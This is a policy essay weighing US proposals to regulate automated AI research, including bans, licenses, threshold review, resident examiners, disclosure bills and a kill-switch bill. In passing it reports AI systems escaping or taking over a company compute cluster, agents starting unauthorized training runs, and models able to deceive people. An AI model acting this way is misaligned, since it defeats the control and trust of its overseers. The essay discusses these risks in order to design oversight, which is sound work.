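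Nonproliferation is also based on the assumption that the danger comes from the wrong people getting the technology. With research automation, some of the danger is that the first companies to have it might lose control of their own systems. A rule that kept the technology inside three well-guarded companies would not reduce that risk, and could increase it if secrecy left fewer outsiders able to spot a mistake. For this risk, bank supervision and laboratory safety are closer precedents than controls on enrichment, because they are meant to make those who have a dangerous capability use it carefully.

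## Proposals to regulate AI research automation and the precedents they follow

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for a pause. It claimed that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace it is a good response.

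The letter gave no specific evidence, so IFP assessed the claims itself. It found the first claim uncertain but supported by data. For example, in a simple METR forecast, AI does over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that full automation could arrive by 2028. The other two claims depend more on qualitative arguments. IFP also considers "pacing" a vague term, which may be why the heads of rival companies have been able to endorse it. Pacing could mean a ban, a license, a review, a resident inspector or only a duty to publish figures. Governments have tried all of these on other technologies, and the versions proposed for AI tend to have the same weaknesses.

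### Bans and licenses

Two proposals from progressive lawmakers resemble the controls on enrichment, because they would ban the most dangerous activity and license the rest. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the Human Control Over AI Act in late September. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) describes a summary of its provisions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) covers the bill's text, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds details of the approval process.

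| | Khanna | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls | Systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| How long | Until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity | Permanently, with a pause on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new department has its staff and rules |
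| Licensing | Licenses to train and deploy models | A charter for each company, plans submitted before development, and approval before public release |
| Criminal penalties | For staff who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorized system | Up to 20 years in prison |

Congress has passed neither. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Democrats won majorities in November, but unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills, and Trump could still veto any that passed.

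Enrichment controls work partly because officials can measure what a plant produces, but Khanna's ban has no such measure. At the leading companies, AI systems help build their successors while people direct the work. A ban that covers only systems that improve themselves without human involvement would restrict nothing that Anthropic has reported doing. If the ban covers any AI contribution to the next model, it would stop most of Anthropic's research, since Claude at least collaborates on over 90 percent of it. Congress could set the limit somewhere in between, but a company might then satisfy the law by having an employee approve each step without reading it.

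The Sanders–Casar pause sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for training runs. A run of that size costs about $17 million if an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour, so the pause would affect many companies that are nowhere near superintelligence. But it might not cover automated research that uses existing models without training new ones, unless officials count that research as developing an advanced system.

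Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. This wording resembles the "readily be converted" test for gun kits and, like that test, is meant to cover products that are almost finished. Without it, a company could skip the last stage of training and sell a system that falls just short of the definition. But the gun law named the starter gun, which gave judges something to compare a kit with, and the summary names no comparable example.

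The ease of modifying an AI model can also change after its release. Completing a gun kit will take about the same work next year as it does now, but a new training method can turn an old model into a much stronger one. A company could therefore publish a legal model that becomes illegal a year later because of someone else's discovery. This is harsh under a proposal whose penalties include long prison sentences and a "corporate death penalty".

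It is also unclear how the bill treats warning signs. Roll Call reports that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions, while Stan describes self-modification as something for the department to watch for. The difference is large because almost any capable chatbot can deceive someone. That ability is a sensible reason for closer inspection, but a ban based on it could cover most models already on sale.

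The pause would end when the new department is fully staffed and has clear rules, which could take years. The 2014 funding pause on risky virus research lasted more than three years, even though the agencies involved already existed. A president could also prolong the AI pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by approving weak rules.

If foreign developers are only months behind, they could overtake American companies during a long pause. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Both proposals call for international agreements and export controls. But once an American pause had begun, China would have less reason to offer anything in return. The Baruch Plan failed partly because the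 two sides disagreed about which had to give up its advantage first.

Supporters think the danger justifies a blunt rule. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told Cappelletti that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". If he is right, losing some useful research would matter little by comparison. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wants "a more measured approach".

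### Reviewing research above a threshold

IFP's own plan is closer to the oversight of gain-of-function research, in which most work goes ahead and officials closely review a defined part of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, would write guidelines in advance. These would set thresholds for the automated research most likely to cause severe harm and specify how much human oversight it needs. If a company crossed a threshold, officials would consider ways to move chips and researchers from that research to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, or making further automation safer.

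Suppose a company uses 40 percent of its chips for automated research and agrees to halve that share. This frees a fifth of its computing power for paying customers and safety work, so the company loses much less than it would in a shutdown. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP mainly wants to avoid weekly or daily jumps as large as the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos models.

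Thresholds are attractive partly because people who disagree about the future can still agree on them. Anyone who expects progress to level off should think the threshold will never be reached and the rule will have little effect on them. They could still object to creating a new authority that might be misused. IFP shares that concern, and its criteria for near-term measures include avoiding such an authority, limiting any slowdown in the spread of existing AI, and not putting cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage.

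Setting the thresholds is the hard part, and IFP leaves it to CAISI. IFP does not think present levels of automation justify using them. The 2026 biology policy, which doesn't define "substantial risk", shows that a threshold expressed in words can leave researchers guessing. It can also be unclear whether a project counts as safety work. Training an agent to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better researcher, so a company told to move its chips to safety work could continue much of its old program by calling it safety work.

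Reviewers of AI research have an advantage over reviewers of virus experiments because they can follow the agents' logs and the rate of progress during the work, instead of relying entirely on predictions. They would need enough staff to do this. IFP recommends 184 people and at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Anthropic spent more than $84 million on computing in an average day last summer.

Another approach is to set rules for how companies run automated research, whatever its subject. Clymer, Duan and colleagues did this in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). They began with a 2024 statement by an international group of scientists that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance, and noted that nobody had settled what meaningful approval requires. They recommended that developers:

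- understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI does the work
- detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorized training runs
- quickly tell their governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research
- protect critical software from theft

OpenAI's models took over a company computing cluster the following year, so the concern about misused computing power was reasonable. These safeguards resemble laboratory safety rules, which apply even to experiments nobody expects to go wrong. Such rules avoid much of the guesswork of reviewing projects one at a time. But the company still decides whether its own staff understand enough, much as virus researchers make the first judgment about their own experiments.

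### Examiners inside the companies

Bank supervision offers a way to check those judgments. Several proposals would place outsiders inside AI companies, much as bank examiners work inside the largest banks. Khanna's independent auditors would work in every frontier laboratory and report directly to the new agency. IFP wants CAISI to place staff in the companies so that the government knows about major research projects, internal use of unreleased models and attitudes to risk. Those staff would mostly observe and advise, whereas bank examiners can order changes.

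Koonin doubts that anyone could limit AI development worldwide but accepts that a government can hold companies on its own territory to account. Examiners need only this domestic authority, so they would do nothing about a laboratory in another country. They would be most useful against the danger that a company loses control of its own systems, because they could see internal models long before the public does. They would be much less useful for slowing the worldwide pace of research.

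Banks tolerate examiners partly in return for the benefits of a banking license. Khanna's bill would give AI companies permission to train and sell models, which is valuable but feels less like a reward, since they can already do both without it. IFP suggests government contracts that could include subsidized computing for safety teams. That might make a company more welcoming to examiners, though the sums would have to be large to matter to a business that spends billions of dollars a quarter on chips.

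Bank regulators can also tighten some limits in small steps, an approach that gets less attention in the AI proposals. The closest example is the common limits on pretraining loss proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist. A regulator could instead cap the share of a company's chips that run automated research, lower the cap from, say, 40 to 35 percent, and reverse the change if it did more harm than good. An examiner would have to check the share continuously, because a company could otherwise move its agents to other work on the day of an inspection, much as Lehman Brothers moved assets off its books at the end of a quarter. Research might also shift to developers outside the rule, as lending shifted to less regulated firms when governments tightened bank regulation.

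Khanna would also require AI companies to carry extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. This partly answers Shavell's point that people who cannot pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to prevent it. An insurer has its own money at stake and can charge careless companies more. But no insurer could pay for a pandemic, and a requirement that starts at release would not cover accidents with internal models.

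### Disclosure first

Disclosure rules place a lighter burden on companies and would be useful even if automation turns out to be harmless. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to the July letter. Under the act, CAISI would track how far AI systems research and develop their successors and would test new models for that ability before release. Its evaluators could also ask companies for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. These requests are part of the testing agreements between the government and companies, so their value depends on which companies sign and how fully they answer.

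IFP describes three other federal bills that would apply to models companies use internally:

| Bill | Introduced | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 | Stronger protection for people who report security flaws, legal violations or dangers to the public |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | June 2026 | Incident reports that extend to internal models, including some that can automate AI research |
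| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | A public account of how risk assessments affect internal use, confidential reports on catastrophic risks, and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours |

The definition in the AI Incident Reporting Act may have a gap. It includes an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Most research agents act on an engineer's instructions, so a company could argue that they were prompted and fall outside this provision. Removing the words "when unprompted" would fix the problem.

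California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but IFP says neither law would have made OpenAI disclose the July escape. IFP would still require companies to publish only information about managing risk, not all their research metrics. It would rely on employees and industry groups to revive the older habit of publishing scientific results.

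Disclosure rules, like nuclear safeguards, can miss undeclared work and cannot stop a violation on their own. Nuclear safeguards missed Iraq's undeclared program and did not stop North Korea's first test. Whistleblowers and resident examiners could help detect undeclared work, but someone would still have to act on what they found.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has called for a joint congressional committee, which would at least make someone in Congress clearly responsible for the subject. The closest model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program from 1946 to 1977. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee fully informed, and its members became experts. They also strongly promoted nuclear power, and critics complained that the committee was too close to the industry it oversaw. The same could happen to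 a committee on AI, especially if most of its information came from a few companies.

### Controlling dangerous results instead

Opponents of these proposals can argue that the government should leave AI research alone and control only its dangerous results. Most automated research is ordinary software work, and regulators cannot easily separate out the risky part. Causing harm usually requires a more specific step, such as ordering DNA or attacking a computer network. Rules that target those steps also work against people who never used an advanced model. Society will have lost nothing by taking this approach if automation speeds up research less than its advocates expect.

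The best precedent for this view is encryption, where export controls hurt American companies and internet users without keeping the technology from foreign buyers. After the government relaxed the controls in 2000, police could still prosecute people for the crimes they used encryption to hide. Investigators lost access to some evidence, but the wider use of encryption protected banking, shopping and private messages.

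Encryption is mainly a defensive tool, though, and a mistake about it was unlikely to cause a sudden catastrophe. Loss of control over an AI system is also hard to treat as a later result, because it can happen inside the company while the research is under way. The AI Kill Switch Act is meant to address such systems without restricting research in general. The bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the means to do so and report incidents.

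In a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents can release products faster. That is plausible for models on a company's own servers, but a shutdown order cannot stop copies of a model that has escaped or whose weights are public, and it comes too late if nobody notices the danger. The bill's power to slow a model would also let officials restrict automated research whenever they thought the system doing it was dangerous.

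The case for controlling only results depends most on whether defenders can keep up. Suppose AI progress creates one serious new threat a year, and defenders need six months to deal with each. If research becomes five times as fast and defense does not, five threats arrive each year and defenders can deal with only two. There would be no backlog if AI sped up defense equally. AI may well make writing a software patch five times faster, but it probably won't speed up installing the patch in every hospital, or replacing old DNA synthesizers in thousands of laboratories, by that much.
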